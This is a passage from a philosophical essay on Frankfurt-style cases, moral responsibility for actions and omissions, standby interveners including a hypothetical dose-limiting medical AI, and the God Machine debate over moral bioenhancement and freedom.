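Cova's main reply is that Frankfurt cases can be used against PAP in two ways, and that Levy's argument affects only one. The indirect argument begins with an ordinary voter who is responsible for his vote. It then adds Black and concludes that Jones is responsible too, because an idle Black makes no difference. Levy disputes the claim that Black makes no difference.

In the direct argument, we leave out the comparison and judge from Jones's case alone that he is responsible, although he could not have done otherwise. This argument is consistent with Black having taken away some ability, because if Jones is responsible without that ability, responsibility does not require it.

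To test whether people judge such cases directly, Cova gave 200 people in the United States a story about a security guard who decides to steal a car. If he had not decided to steal it on his own, a device in his brain would have made him do so at the same moment. Cova analysed the answers of the 179 participants who agreed that the guard could not have avoided the theft, and 163 of them (91 per cent) held him responsible. Fewer than half said they had compared the story with one without the device. Among those who said they had not, 89 per cent still held him responsible. When participants explained their answers, they mostly mentioned that the guard had made a decision or had acted on his own.

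These results support the claim that people can reach the verdict without consciously making the comparison, but they do not show that the verdict is correct. Levy (2014) replied in *Countering Cova* that a judgement about a single case can also rest on hidden assumptions. Someone who says that the guard acted "on his own" may already have decided, without noticing, that the device was not part of him.

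Cova and Naar reply in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?* that our judgements about enablers and disablers are consistent once we ask the same question about both. Levy asks whether Jillian is responsible for *failing to save* the child, but whether a voter is responsible for *voting Republican*. Suppose instead that Jillian has no phobia and decides not to help. She is responsible for failing to save the child. Now add a disabler who would have prevented her from deciding to help. Cova and Naar judge that she is no longer responsible for failing to save the child, because she could not have saved it. Here an idle disabler removes responsibility for something, just as an idle enabler added it.

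By the same reasoning, Jones is responsible for voting for Reagan but not for failing to vote for Carter. An unused override can therefore affect what someone is responsible for, even though she is still responsible for the choice she made. This does not weaken the case against PAP, which is about what people have done.

### A backup for life

Cova and Naar return to the distinction between general and specific abilities to explain why Jones keeps the capacities that matter most. Someone who could intervene but does not can easily change a person's specific abilities, because these depend on her present situation. The capacity to respond to reasons is a general ability, so they would not expect Black's brief presence to affect it.

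One of the paper's reviewers asked what would happen if the standby party accompanied someone for her whole life. Cova and Naar respond with the example of a woman who cannot swim. If her fairy godmother gives her a potion that would let her swim for an hour, and she never drinks it, she has not become a swimmer. But suppose the godmother gives her a necklace that would make her swim like a champion whenever she decided to, and she wears it everywhere for years, although she hates water and never goes in. Cova and Naar think we would probably say that she can swim, in the general sense. The necklace, unlike the potion, has become part of her usual circumstances.

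They accept that a lifelong disabler could also take away a general ability, but this does not worry them because Black is concerned with only one decision in the standard cases. A standby AI that someone used every day for years would be much more like the necklace. Their defence of Jones therefore does not automatically extend to the AI's user, and Levy's challenge may be more serious for her than for Jones.

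A glass that spends fifty years in padding is fragile all that time, which suggests a different answer. Cova and Naar are sympathetic to the view that general abilities are real properties, which exist regardless of what would or could happen. On that view, it is not obvious why wearing a necklace for longer should turn a non-swimmer into a swimmer. The verdict about the necklace fits better with a weaker view they also describe, on which a person's general abilities depend on what she would do if she tried in normal circumstances.

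### What the AI lets through

When a human and an AI are closely coupled, it makes a practical difference whether the idle AI is part of the mechanism. Suppose Hanna, a hospital doctor, has a standby AI connected to her brain. If she decided to prescribe less than 5 or more than 20 milligrams of a certain drug, the AI would change her decision to the nearest permitted dose. She decides on 10 milligrams, and the AI does nothing. If a blood test had shown that the patient needed 30, she would have noticed and decided on 30, and the AI would have changed her decision to 20.

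If the AI is outside the mechanism, Fischer and Ravizza's test gives the same result for Hanna as for Jones. We hold her ordinary deliberation fixed, leave out the AI and ask what she would have done about the blood test. She would have prescribed 30, so she is still responsive.

If the AI is part of the mechanism, we must keep it in place when we imagine the blood test. The combined mechanism can then respond to reasons for any dose between 5 and 20 milligrams, but it can never act on a reason for 30.

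Even so, the mechanism could pass the test of moderate responsiveness, because Hanna recognises reasons in a regular pattern and the mechanism would react to at least one of them, such as a sufficient reason to prescribe 15 milligrams. Black's computer lets Jones vote only one way, so if it were part of his mechanism, he would fail the test. How wide a range of choices the standby party permits can therefore affect guidance control, but only if that party is part of the mechanism.

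A stricter test requires the mechanism to be able to react to the *actual* reason for doing otherwise, and it gives a different result. Suppose the blood test really does call for 30 milligrams. Hanna knows this but prescribes 10, because a larger dose would mean more paperwork. The AI again does nothing. If the AI is outside the mechanism, she can be fully responsible for the inadequate dose. If the AI is inside it, the mechanism could not have acted on the reason for 30, so she would have an excuse at least for not prescribing 30, though she could still have prescribed 20.

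It seems wrong to excuse Hanna's laziness because of an AI that had nothing to do with it. We can instead treat her as Cova and Naar treat the voter. She could not have delivered 30 milligrams, so she is not responsible for failing to do so, but she is responsible for choosing 10. This gives her the excuse she deserves without counting the AI as part of her mechanism.

### Where the boundary could lie

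However, we cannot use our reaction to Hanna's laziness to settle where the boundary is. If we decide what belongs to a mechanism from our intuitions about responsibility, we cannot then use the mechanism to justify those intuitions. Levy made this objection to Clarke, who had distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic capacities.

According to Fischer, a mechanism includes only what actually helped to produce the action. An AI that merely watches and lets Hanna's decision take effect is therefore not part of the mechanism. An AI that had to release each decision before it took effect would be harder to classify, because it would contribute to every prescription, including those it left unchanged. Even then, it might belong to the process that carries out her decisions and not to the one by which she makes them. The answer also depends on whether absences can be causes. If they can, as Sartorio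 holds, the AI's not intervening may be one of the causes of everything Hanna does.

To apply the parity principle, we can ask how we would classify a process that did the same job inside Hanna's brain. If her own caution would have stopped her from going above 20 milligrams, we would probably count it as part of how she deliberates, even on days when it had nothing to stop. Yet we set aside Ann's kleptomania. This may be because caution responds to reasons, while the kleptomania would have made Ann steal regardless of her reasons. If so, there would be a stronger case for counting an AI as part of Hanna's mechanism if it weighed evidence about the patient than if it enforced a fixed limit.

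Long use is better evidence that a device has changed a person's abilities than that it belongs to the mechanism behind her choices, although the necklace example may make length of use seem relevant to the mechanism too. A prisoner's cell can be part of his usual circumstances for years, limiting what he can do without becoming part of how he thinks.

Fischer's criterion is the easiest to apply without first deciding whom to blame, since an engineer could check whether the AI had altered or released anything. But a record of interventions could miss an AI's influence on someone it never overrides. If Hanna has stopped considering doses above 20 milligrams because she knows the AI would change them, the AI has affected her reasoning.

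## What control and what responsibility does the standby party have?

An engineer can check whether Hanna's AI altered a prescription, but that check doesn't show what else the AI could have done. If Hanna prescribes a harmful dose and the AI lets it through, we also want to know whether the AI, or whoever runs it, could have stopped her.

Black programmed his computer to secure a vote for Reagan, so it could not have stopped Jones from voting for Reagan or turned him towards Carter. The computer is a *one-sided* backup, meaning that it can secure one result but not the opposite one. Suppose Black had instead kept a switch that let him produce a vote for either candidate. He would then be a *two-sided* backup. If Jones voted for Reagan unprompted, Black would be pleased and leave the switch alone. The events would look the same as before, but Black would have had regulative control over how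 Jones voted because he could have brought about either vote.

Jones is also worse off in one respect. With the computer in his head, he could at least make sure of a vote for Reagan. With the two-sided Black watching, he cannot make sure of anything, because Black could reverse either choice. (Whether this makes Jones less free even if Black never acts is a question for Pettit's theory of domination.)

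A one-sided backup can briefly gain regulative control. If Jones leans towards Carter, a person operating the device can either step in and make him vote for Reagan or hold back and let him vote for Carter. She has that choice only because Jones first leaned towards Carter.

Black, in Frankfurt's original case, seems to have two-sided control, since a hypnotist who can make Jones decide one way could presumably make him decide the other. Sally's driving instructor also has two-sided control if he has his own steering wheel. If he has only a brake, he can stop the car but not make it go. Hanna could prescribe many different doses, so we have to consider her AI's control over each one separately. It can prevent a dose of 30 milligrams, but it has no control over whether she prescribes 10 or 12.

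### Watching and doing nothing

In Frankfurt's later account of action, a driver can guide a coasting car just by being ready to correct its course. This suggests that Black guides Jones's vote in the same way. Di Nucci remarks in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that, on this account, Black takes part even when he does nothing.

Di Nucci's main argument is that this account undermines Frankfurt's own case against PAP, because it implies that Jones would not be acting if Black took over, a view Alvarez also holds.

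Di Nucci also considers a lighter intervention, in which Black grabs the wheel just long enough to take the right exit and then lets Jones drive on. But Jones was heading somewhere else and would presumably turn back. To be sure of the result, Black would have to keep intervening, which amounts to taking over.

The comparison between Black and the coasting driver has a weakness, because Jones is making up his own mind, whereas nobody else is steering the coasting car. A father who runs beside his daughter's bicycle, ready to catch it, is looking after her, but she is the one riding. Similarly, Black's readiness to intervene may make him a participant in Jones's vote without making it his own vote.

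Fischer and Ravizza's theory gives a clearer answer because it lets us ask whether Black guides his own *inaction*. For Fischer, the mechanism behind an omission is whatever leads the agent to do what she does instead. Black sits and watches a monitor instead of pressing a button. If his own deliberation leads him to do this, and he would act differently for a good enough reason, he has guidance control over not intervening. If he has fallen asleep at the monitor, he lacks that control, although he may be to blame for dozing off.

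Guiding his inaction doesn't yet make Black responsible for its results. He might have pressed every button he had without changing anything.

### The child John could not have saved

In Fischer's main example of an omission, John is walking along a beach when he sees a child struggling in the water. John thinks he could easily save the child but can't be bothered, so he walks on. He does not know that sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. John may well be responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying. But Fischer thinks he is not responsible for *failing to save* the child, who would have died whatever he did.

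Cases like this suggest that responsibility for an omission requires an alternative even if responsibility for an action does not, as Fischer argued in *Responsibility and Failure*. Frankfurt replied with a variant without sharks, in which John never considers a rescue. If he had begun to, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven out the thought. This John could not have saved the child either, yet Frankfurt holds him responsible for not saving it, and Fischer came to agree.

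To explain the difference without appealing to alternatives, Fischer uses a test with two stages. An agent has guidance control over an omission that affects the outside world if:

1. Her failure to move in a certain way comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.
2. The result is sensitive to that failure. If she had moved in that way, the same kind of process had followed, and no new "triggering event" had occurred, the result would have been different.

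A triggering event is an event that would start a causal chain leading to the result. Fischer leaves out triggering events that did not happen, for the same reason he leaves out Black's computer when he assesses Jones's deliberation.

John passes the first stage in both stories. He also passes the second stage in Frankfurt's variant, because the child would have lived if John had swum out. He fails the second stage in the story with sharks in the water, because swimming out would not have helped.

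Clarke and Alison McIntyre propose a similar requirement, that the agent would have succeeded if she had decided to act and tried. But McIntyre thinks Fischer's test makes people responsible for too much. In her example, a guest at a dinner for insect experts politely declines some fried crickets. She feels no disgust, but to accept them she would have had to look more closely, and then she would have been too revolted to eat any. McIntyre doubts that the guest is responsible for not eating the crickets if she, constituted as she is, could not have eaten them in any possible situation. Fischer replies that the guest is responsible, because her revulsion had no more to do with her refusal than the irresistible desire had to do with John's.

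Another of Fischer's examples is a bigger problem for his test because it includes standby parties. A thief thinks about robbing an elderly man whose car has a flat tyre, and decides against it. Neither knows that five Mafia gunmen are guarding the car and would have shot the thief if he had tried. Fischer says the thief is not responsible for failing to rob the man.

The test does not obviously support this. The shooting never happened, and it would have led to the man not being robbed. If it counts as a triggering event, we have to leave it out. Without it the robbery would have succeeded, so the thief passes both stages and is responsible. Fischer could answer that the shooting would only have blocked a robbery, not started a chain of causes leading to its absence. But the verdict here depends on the notion of a triggering event, which he admits is imprecise at the boundaries.

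*The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* (2016) uses a similar case to argue against Frankfurt. This time the sharks are in a pen, and someone would release them if John went into the water. The paper argues that if John is not responsible for failing to save the child here, he is also not responsible when an irresistible desire would have stopped him. And if he is not responsible in that case, Matthew is not responsible for *rescuing* a child when irresistible guilt would have made him do it anyway.

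Anyone who wants to praise Matthew has to reject one of these steps. Cova and Naar can reject the last one, since they treat actions differently from omissions. Fischer has to reject an earlier one, because he holds John responsible in the version with the desire.

Byrd (2007), in *Moral responsibility and omissions*, also finds a problem with Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of failures to act. He concludes that only a rational agent can be the counterfactual intervener. That would disqualify Matthew's guilt and the faulty steering gear in Fischer's driving example.

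### Jack and the mayor

The two-stage test also applies to the results of what people do. *The Inevitable* (Fischer and Ravizza 1992) gives an example in which Sam tells his friend Jack that he plans to murder the mayor. Jack likes the plan but worries that Sam might waver, so he secretly puts a device in Sam's brain that would make him go through with it if he did. Sam doesn't waver, and he shoots the mayor without the device playing any part.

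Sam could not have prevented the mayor's death, because Jack would have made him shoot. But if Sam had not fired, and Jack's device had stayed idle as it actually did, the mayor would have lived. Fischer and Ravizza therefore hold Sam responsible for the death as well as the shooting.

They contrast Sam with Joan, who sees that someone else has launched a missile at Washington. She can deflect it to a less populated part of the city but can't keep it from hitting the city. If she deflects it, she may be responsible for where it lands, but not for the bombing itself. No movement of hers would have prevented the bombing, even if we set aside other events that could have caused it but did not happen.

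Fischer and Ravizza call Jack no better than Sam, but they apply the test only to Sam. Under the same test, Jack's responsibility depends on what he could have done. His device could only have made Sam shoot, so using it would not have saved the mayor. But Jack knew about the plan and could have warned the police. If a warning would have saved the mayor, Jack is responsible for failing to prevent the death.

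If the device could also have stopped Sam, Jack would be responsible for not using it, just as John would be if he could have reached the child. Jack's responsibility need not reduce Sam's. Fischer and Ravizza describe two assassins who shoot a president at the same moment, neither knowing about the other. Either bullet alone would have been fatal. They suggest that each assassin may be "fully (although not solely) responsible" for the death, even if people tend to talk about sharing the blame in such cases.

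### Who could have guaranteed a different result?

Some computer scientists assign responsibility for an outcome to whoever had the power to prevent it. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point before it occurred, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Naumov and Tao call this counterfactual responsibility and trace it to "Frankfurt's principle of alternative possibilities", although Frankfurt stated that principle to refute it.

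A party can be responsible in this sense without being at fault. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a driver who brakes at a yellow light and is hit by a lorry that is too heavy to stop in time. By their definition, the careful driver is responsible for the collision because he could have guaranteed that it didn't happen by driving on, while the lorry driver had no way to guarantee this.

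Order matters too. In an example from Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, 15 kilograms of a pollutant are enough to kill the fish in a river, and two factories have 20 kilograms each. Factory A decides first whether to dump its waste, and factory B decides after seeing what A has done. Let p_a be true if A dumps its waste and p_b be true if B does. The conditions for responsibility are then:

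- A is responsible if (p_a ∨ p_b) ∧ ∃p_a ∀p_b ¬(p_a ∨ p_b).
- B is responsible if (p_a ∨ p_b) ∧ ∃p_b ¬(p_a ∨ p_b).

The first half of each formula means that the fish die. The second half of A's formula means that A had a choice that would have saved them whatever B did, and the second half of B's means that B had a choice that would have saved them given what A actually did.

Suppose A dumps its waste and B does not. A could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because B might have killed them. B could not have saved them either, because A had already dumped enough to kill them. So nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call a responsibility gap. If A had not dumped its waste but B had, B alone would have been responsible.

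A one-sided backup has this structure. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) tells a version of Frankfurt's story in which Jones kills Smith with poison. If Jones had not, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. Jones corresponds to factory A and Black to factory B. Jones could not have guaranteed that Smith would live, and once Jones had used the poison, Black could not save Smith, so by the strategy test nobody is responsible for his death.

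If Black also has an antidote, his control is two-sided. He can save Smith if Jones uses the poison and have Smith shot if Jones does not. Black can secure either outcome whatever Jones does, which makes him what Naumov and Tao call a *dictator* at that point in the process. Jones can't guarantee either outcome. If Jones poisons Smith and Black does not intervene, then under the test Black is responsible and Jones is not responsible at all.

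Naumov and Tao give a less violent example with the same feature. A dean can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. She is responsible for the result even if she passes the question on, because she could have settled it either way. No committee member is ever responsible, because no single vote can guarantee a result.

When there are two possible outcomes and everyone knows what has happened so far, someone is responsible whichever outcome occurs if and only if each possible course of events includes a moment when a single agent could have ensured either outcome. The proof of this does not extend to three outcomes, because an agent might then be able to prevent any particular one without being able to choose which of the others occurs.

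An agent with incomplete information must also know which strategy would work. In Naumov and Tao's example, Alice holds out a long straw and a short one, and Bob draws without knowing which is which. He could have drawn the other straw, but it would be unfair to hold him responsible for drawing the wrong one. Similarly, if Black has a button that reverses Jones's vote but Black cannot see how Jones is voting, he could produce either result but doesn't know whether pressing the button would produce the one he wants.

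Jiang and Naumov add *second-order* responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible for the outcome. Factory A has it because B would have been responsible for any deaths that followed if A had not dumped its waste. By this definition, Jones is second-order responsible in the poisoning case if Black decides what to do only after seeing Jones's choice.

The answer changes if Black sets up an automatic device beforehand, because he then moves first. If he had not installed the device, Jones could have guaranteed Smith's survival and would have been responsible for killing him. So Black has the second-order responsibility. This result comes from applying Jiang and Naumov's definition to a device like the one in Fischer's voting case, and it shows what Black did wrong even if the device never operates.

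As a general account of moral responsibility, though, the strategy test has implausible results. Jones deliberately poisons Smith, yet he is excused under the test because of a man he has never heard of. Anyone persuaded by Frankfurt will take this as a reason to reject the test rather than as evidence of a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov mention a rival idea, that a person is responsible for taking an action that made the outcome certain. On this view, Jones would be responsible if Black could not save Smith, but not if Black had the antidote, because the poison would not have made Smith's death certain.

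### Who caused Smith's death?

Beckers requires an agent to have caused the outcome, not to have been able to prevent it. He represents the poisoning with a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on others. Every variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

- JP: Jones poisons Smith.
- BM: Black gives Jones a gun and manipulates him.
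- JS: Jones shoots Smith.
- SD: Smith dies.

Black manipulates Jones only if Jones does not use the poison (BM = ¬JP), Jones shoots only if Black manipulates him (JS = BM), and Smith dies if Jones either poisons or shoots him (SD = JP ∨ JS). In the actual sequence, Jones uses the poison (JP = 1), so Black does not manipulate him (BM = 0), Jones does not shoot (JS = 0), and Smith dies (SD = 1).

If we change JP to 0 and let the equations determine the other variables, BM and JS become 1 and Smith still dies, so his death does not depend on the poison in the simple sense that he would have lived without it. But if we hold JS at its actual value of 0 and change JP to 0, Smith lives. This is enough to make the poisoning a cause under one standard definition of causation, developed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Holding JS fixed resembles Fischer and Ravizza's approach, since both keep the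 unused backup out of the imagined situation.

Beckers prefers a definition based on sufficient sets. A cause must be a necessary part of a set of actual facts that would guarantee the effect, whatever values the other variables had. JP = 1 alone guarantees Smith's death, so Black's inaction, BM = 0, adds nothing to the guarantee and is not a cause. Beckers also requires that the opposite choice would not have led to the death by the same route. JP = 1 meets this condition, because without the poison Smith would have died by way of Black and the gun.

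A simpler model can wrongly make Black a cause of Smith's death even though he did nothing. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use variables for people's strategies instead of events, and Beckers writes their treatment as SD = JP ∨ B, where B = 1 means that Black has adopted his plan. Black has adopted it, so JP and B are both 1. Each is enough for Smith's death, so Black is a cause in this model. Beckers objects that a conditional plan is not an event and that it is unclear how it could be a cause.

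The problem is how B is defined, not the form of the equation. If B = 1 means that Black actually intervenes, and we add B = ¬JP, then B = 0 in the actual sequence and only the poisoning caused the death.

Causing an outcome isn't enough for responsibility, because a person may have had no idea what would happen. Beckers therefore adds an epistemic condition, which concerns the agent's own beliefs about the probabilities. She must have had another option that satisfies one of the following:

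1. It would have made the outcome less likely.
2. It would have left the outcome equally likely but made it less likely that *she* would cause it.

Beckers puts the outcome first because of cases like this one. An assassin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that someone else will set off a bomb. He flips his switch, which makes the explosion certain. Because of the way the switches work, this lowers the probability that he will be a cause of the explosion from 60 to 40 per cent. He is still responsible if his switch sets off the bomb, since he knowingly made the explosion more likely.

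Jones meets the first alternative because he does not know about Black and believes that Smith will live unless he uses the poison. But suppose he knew all about Black and was certain that Smith would die either way. He could no longer make the death less likely, but he could have avoided causing it. If he had not used the poison, Black would have produced the death, so by Beckers's definition Jones's choice would not have counted as a cause. Jones would therefore meet the second alternative and still be responsible. Beckers applies the same reasoning to a member of a firing squad who knows that the others will shoot.

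### A Black who could have saved Smith

In Beckers's example, Black can have Smith killed but can't save him. To let Black save him with an antidote, we can add a variable BA, which is 1 if Black gives Smith the antidote, and change the last equation to SD = (JP ∧ ¬BA) ∨ JS. Jones uses the poison and Black doesn't give Smith the antidote, so JP = 1 and BA = 0.

The poison now guarantees Smith's death only in combination with the missing antidote. Each is necessary to that guarantee, so both are causes. If Black knew that the antidote would work, he also meets the epistemic condition. On this extension of Beckers's model, Jones and Black are both responsible.

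| What the idle Black could have secured | Strategy test | Beckers's definition | Fischer and Ravizza's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Smith's death | Nobody | Jones | Jones |
| Smith's death or his survival | Black | Jones and Black | Jones and Black |

The verdict in the first row is Beckers's own, and Fischer and Ravizza reach theirs in the similar case of Sam. The remaining entries come from applying the definitions to these two versions of the story. The strategy test is a good guide to who had regulative control over the outcome, but it does not identify Jones because he had only guidance control.

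The two-sided Black is responsible under all three approaches, but their verdicts might differ if he were a machine. Beckers wants a definition that suits current AI systems, so he counts any action that results from a program running correctly as under the system's control. Fischer and Ravizza also require the agent to see itself as a fair target of praise and blame, and a dosing program probably does not. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

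Suppose Hanna's AI could set any dose but normally accepted hers. By the strategy test, the AI would be responsible for every prescription and Hanna for none, so the manufacturer might have to answer for all of them.

Under the AI's actual limits, Hanna is responsible for prescribing 10 milligrams, because she could have guaranteed a different dose within the permitted range. As before, she is not responsible for the patient's not getting 30 milligrams, and since the AI could not have raised her dose, nobody is. But the person who set the limit at 20 milligrams is second-order responsible, because without that limit Hanna could have ensured that the patient got the full dose.

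## Is a person free if a machine would step in but never does?

Whoever set the limit on Hanna's AI has power over her prescriptions even on days when she chooses 10 milligrams and the AI does nothing. She may be fully responsible for those prescriptions and still wonder how free she is. Philosophers have argued about this kind of freedom mainly through a thought experiment in which a standby machine watches everyone on Earth.

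### The God Machine

Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson introduced the God Machine, a thought experiment set in 2050, in a 2012 paper that Vagena (2018) translated into Greek in *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*. The machine is a computer that monitors every person's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing.

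The machine steps in only to prevent gravely immoral acts such as murder and rape. When someone intends to kill an innocent person and nothing else would stop him, the machine makes him "change his mind". He believes he thought better of it and credits his moral education. The machine does not prevent small lies and infidelities. People disagreed about whether it should also prevent adultery and cheating in exams. The machine itself decided to prevent only acts that would have sent someone to prison, and the prisons then closed.

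The idea comes from Frankfurt. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, recall that they first imagined a "freaky mechanism" in one person's brain that works like Black's device, except that it would block any morally wrong decision. If you decide on your own to do the right thing, the mechanism stays idle, and they think you deserve the same praise as a good person without one. The God Machine does the same for a whole population but permits far more, because it blocks only the worst acts.

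The machine's timing matters. In the 2012 paper, it waits until someone intends to kill, so people can still choose to do evil, although they can't carry it out. That choice is a much more substantial alternative than showing a different brain pattern. In the 2016 version, the machine can also step in when someone is about to decide, which brings it closer to Black's computer.

Jones's case also differs in that he voted, whereas the God Machine mostly ensures that people *don't* do things. Suppose Vera considers poisoning a rival and decides against it. If Cova and Naar are right that an idle backup can remove responsibility for omissions, Vera deserves credit for her decision but not for not killing her rival. Fischer might give her credit for both, since he holds John responsible for not saving the child even when an irresistible desire would have stopped him. Persson and Savulescu's claim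 about praise is therefore easiest to defend when it concerns people's decisions.

### The freedom to fall

Savulescu and Persson devised the machine in reply to the bioethicist John Harris, whose paper *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) criticised proposals to improve people's moral behaviour with drugs or other biomedical techniques. Harris took his central idea from *Paradise Lost*, in which Milton's God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". He argued that autonomy requires the freedom to choose to fall, and that without it goodness cannot be a choice and "there is no virtue in doing what you must".

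This looks like PAP applied to praise, and the idle mechanism is a direct answer to it. But Harris later said he was concerned with liberty, not praiseworthiness, while also insisting that he was talking about moral responsibility. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, tries to make these remarks consistent by reading Harris as holding that responsible agents must be able to make a real difference to the world through their choices. Under the God Machine, Vera's rival survives whatever Vera decides.

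Pugh connects this with Aristotle's view that a flourishing life consists in *acting* virtuously, not just in having a good character. If people's decisions make no difference, they may be unable to live such a life. This would explain why Harris thinks the machine harms even people who never want to do anything wrong.

Pugh also gives reasons to doubt the argument. Perhaps Vera needs control only over whether the good decision is hers or the machine's, and she has that. Or perhaps guidance control is enough for responsibility. Aristotle thought that flourishing depends partly on things like friends and wealth, which other people's crimes can destroy, so preventing those crimes might help more people to flourish. The machine also leaves people free to make a difference in everything short of a grave crime.

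### The locked room and the cancelled passport

Harris compared a machine that never steps in to Locke's locked room, since the man inside is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that he can't leave, but they argue that he stays freely because the lock has no effect on his deliberation. They add a version in which you don't know whether the door is locked. You could check, but you freely choose not to because you want to stay anyway. They find it odd to think that whether you stay freely depends on something you freely chose not to find out.

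Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies with examples of people who lose something without knowing it. In one, the authorities secretly cancel someone's passport, but that person never tries to travel. In another, a seriously ill woman saves painkillers so that she can end her life if it becomes unbearable. Someone replaces them with sugar pills, and she dies without ever trying to take them. Harris thinks it would be odd to say that these people have suffered no harm or loss of freedom.

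He seems right about that, but Persson and Savulescu can agree and still say that the traveller stayed at home freely. Whether someone does a thing freely is a different question from whether she is free to do something else. Locke, whom Harris quotes, drew the same distinction about the man in the locked room.

Harris also argues that anyone who rejects PAP must reject the principle that "ought" implies "can". Persson and Savulescu answer that this principle requires only that you can do what you ought to do. If you ought to stay in the room, you can stay even if you cannot leave. Haji and Hebert would side with Harris, since they tie obligation to having an alternative. If they are right, nobody under a fully effective God Machine would have a duty not to commit murder, which is hard to believe.

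Persson and Savulescu concede that the machine removes an ability. A law against murder threatens people with punishment but leaves them able to kill, whereas the machine makes killing impossible. They accept that this may be a greater interference than law, but think the horror of the acts it prevents justifies the interference. They reject Harris's comparison with selling oneself into slavery, because people would keep nearly all their other freedoms. People could still learn from their moral mistakes, provided the mistakes were no worse than petty theft or tax evasion.

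This concession conflicts with a detail of the 2012 paper. Some "lovers of freedom" take extra moral training and therapy to rid themselves of all their evil intentions. The machine then never has to change their minds, and Savulescu and Persson say that these people keep their complete freedom. But if the machine removes the ability to commit murder, they lose that ability too, even if they no longer want to use it. Similarly, a traveller whose passport has been cancelled still can't go abroad if she then loses interest in going.

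### How much is a bad option worth?

In *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, Diéguez and Véliz (2017) distinguish two features that philosophers commonly associate with free will, having alternatives and self-determination, meaning that the action depends on the agent's own will and not on someone else's. Harris's original objection concerned alternatives, while his later complaint that biomedical techniques bypass people's reasoning concerned self-determination.

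Diéguez and Véliz think a person can lose an alternative without becoming less free. In their example, Jane has a dollar to spend in a shop that sells 99 things, and she chooses a chocolate. If the shop had also sold rat poison, which she has no use for, she would still have bought the chocolate. They think it absurd to call her less free because the shop doesn't sell the poison. Similarly, they argue that a virtuous person who would never seriously consider murder is no less free than a murderer.

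This is convincing as long as nobody has deliberately restricted Jane's choices. Suppose instead that a neighbour who distrusts her had the poison removed and could have anything else removed whenever he liked. She buys the same chocolate and has lost nothing she wanted, but she has good reason to object to his power.

The distinction also separates the people the machine leaves alone from those whose minds it changes. Vera, who decides against murder by herself, keeps her self-determination, while a man whose mind the machine changes loses his, at least for that decision. By Fischer and Ravizza's standards, he deserves no praise for sparing his victim, because the decision did not come from his own mechanism. But he feels as though he had second thoughts, and other people can't tell him apart from Vera. Vera can't be sure that the machine left her alone either, so she may deserve praise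 without anyone, including her, being able to know it.

Even if the machine makes people less free, the loss may be worth accepting. Savulescu and Persson argue that the absence of victims of serious crime would outweigh it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, reports that the philosopher David DeGrazia also warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, while Bronstein doubts that moral perfection would be worth a large loss of autonomy. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, notes that his position resembles a familiar defence of belief in God, on which God allows evil because the freedom to do evil is valuable enough to justify the harm. Persson and Savulescu are not persuaded by that defence, and quote Ivan Karamazov, who asks in Dostoevsky's novel why anyone should need to know good and evil if it requires the torture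 of a child.

### The kindly master

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, argues that this discussion leaves out an important kind of freedom, because freedom is also a relation between people and we need to ask who has power over whom. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived a "republican" conception of freedom in political theory.

Pettit imagines a slave whose master could interfere in every part of the slave's life but happens to be kind and lets him do as he likes. Pettit thinks the slave is not free at all, because he is subject to the master's power whether or not the master uses it. In Pettit's terms, the master *dominates* him. If freedom were just the absence of interference, the slave would be free for as long as the master's kindness lasted.

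Sparrow applies this to the God Machine, which intervenes only to prevent serious wrongdoing but whose techniques could control people's motives more generally. The machine therefore dominates even people it never interferes with, and Sparrow concludes that it removes their freedom altogether by removing their freedom to do wrong.

A defender of the machine could object that it is not like a master, because a master can change his mind. If the machine could do nothing except stop murders, people would not depend on its goodwill. They might still be subject to whoever could reprogram it.

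The machine that Savulescu and Persson describe, by contrast, teaches and develops itself. It decided for itself which acts to prevent, so it could presumably decide to prevent more. Harris similarly argues that a machine able to make the necessary moral judgements would have to think for itself. It might conclude that visual and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineer future children to be incapable of either.

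Pettit's example differs from a Frankfurt case because Black would stop Jones from voting for Carter, whereas the kindly master would let the slave do whatever he chose. If the slave goes to the market, he could have stayed at home, and the master would have allowed it. So he can have regulative control over where he goes and still be unfree in Pettit's sense. Sally is in the opposite position, because her car's faulty steering gear prevents her from turning left but nobody has power over her.

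| Case | Could the agent have done otherwise? | Does someone or something dominate the agent? | Does the agent have guidance control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally with the faulty steering gear | No | No | Yes |
| The kindly master's slave going to market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jones, if Black can produce either vote but wants Reagan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vera deciding against murder under the God Machine | Perhaps, depending on when it would step in | Yes, according to Sparrow | Yes |

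### Whose desires are they?

Pugh relates Sparrow's objection to theories of what makes a desire a person's own. On some theories, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it. A desire produced by the God Machine could meet this condition, because the machine could make a would-be murderer endorse his new decision. On other theories, how the person acquired the desire also matters. On what Pugh calls a *relational* theory, a desire is not her own if another party controlled its formation.

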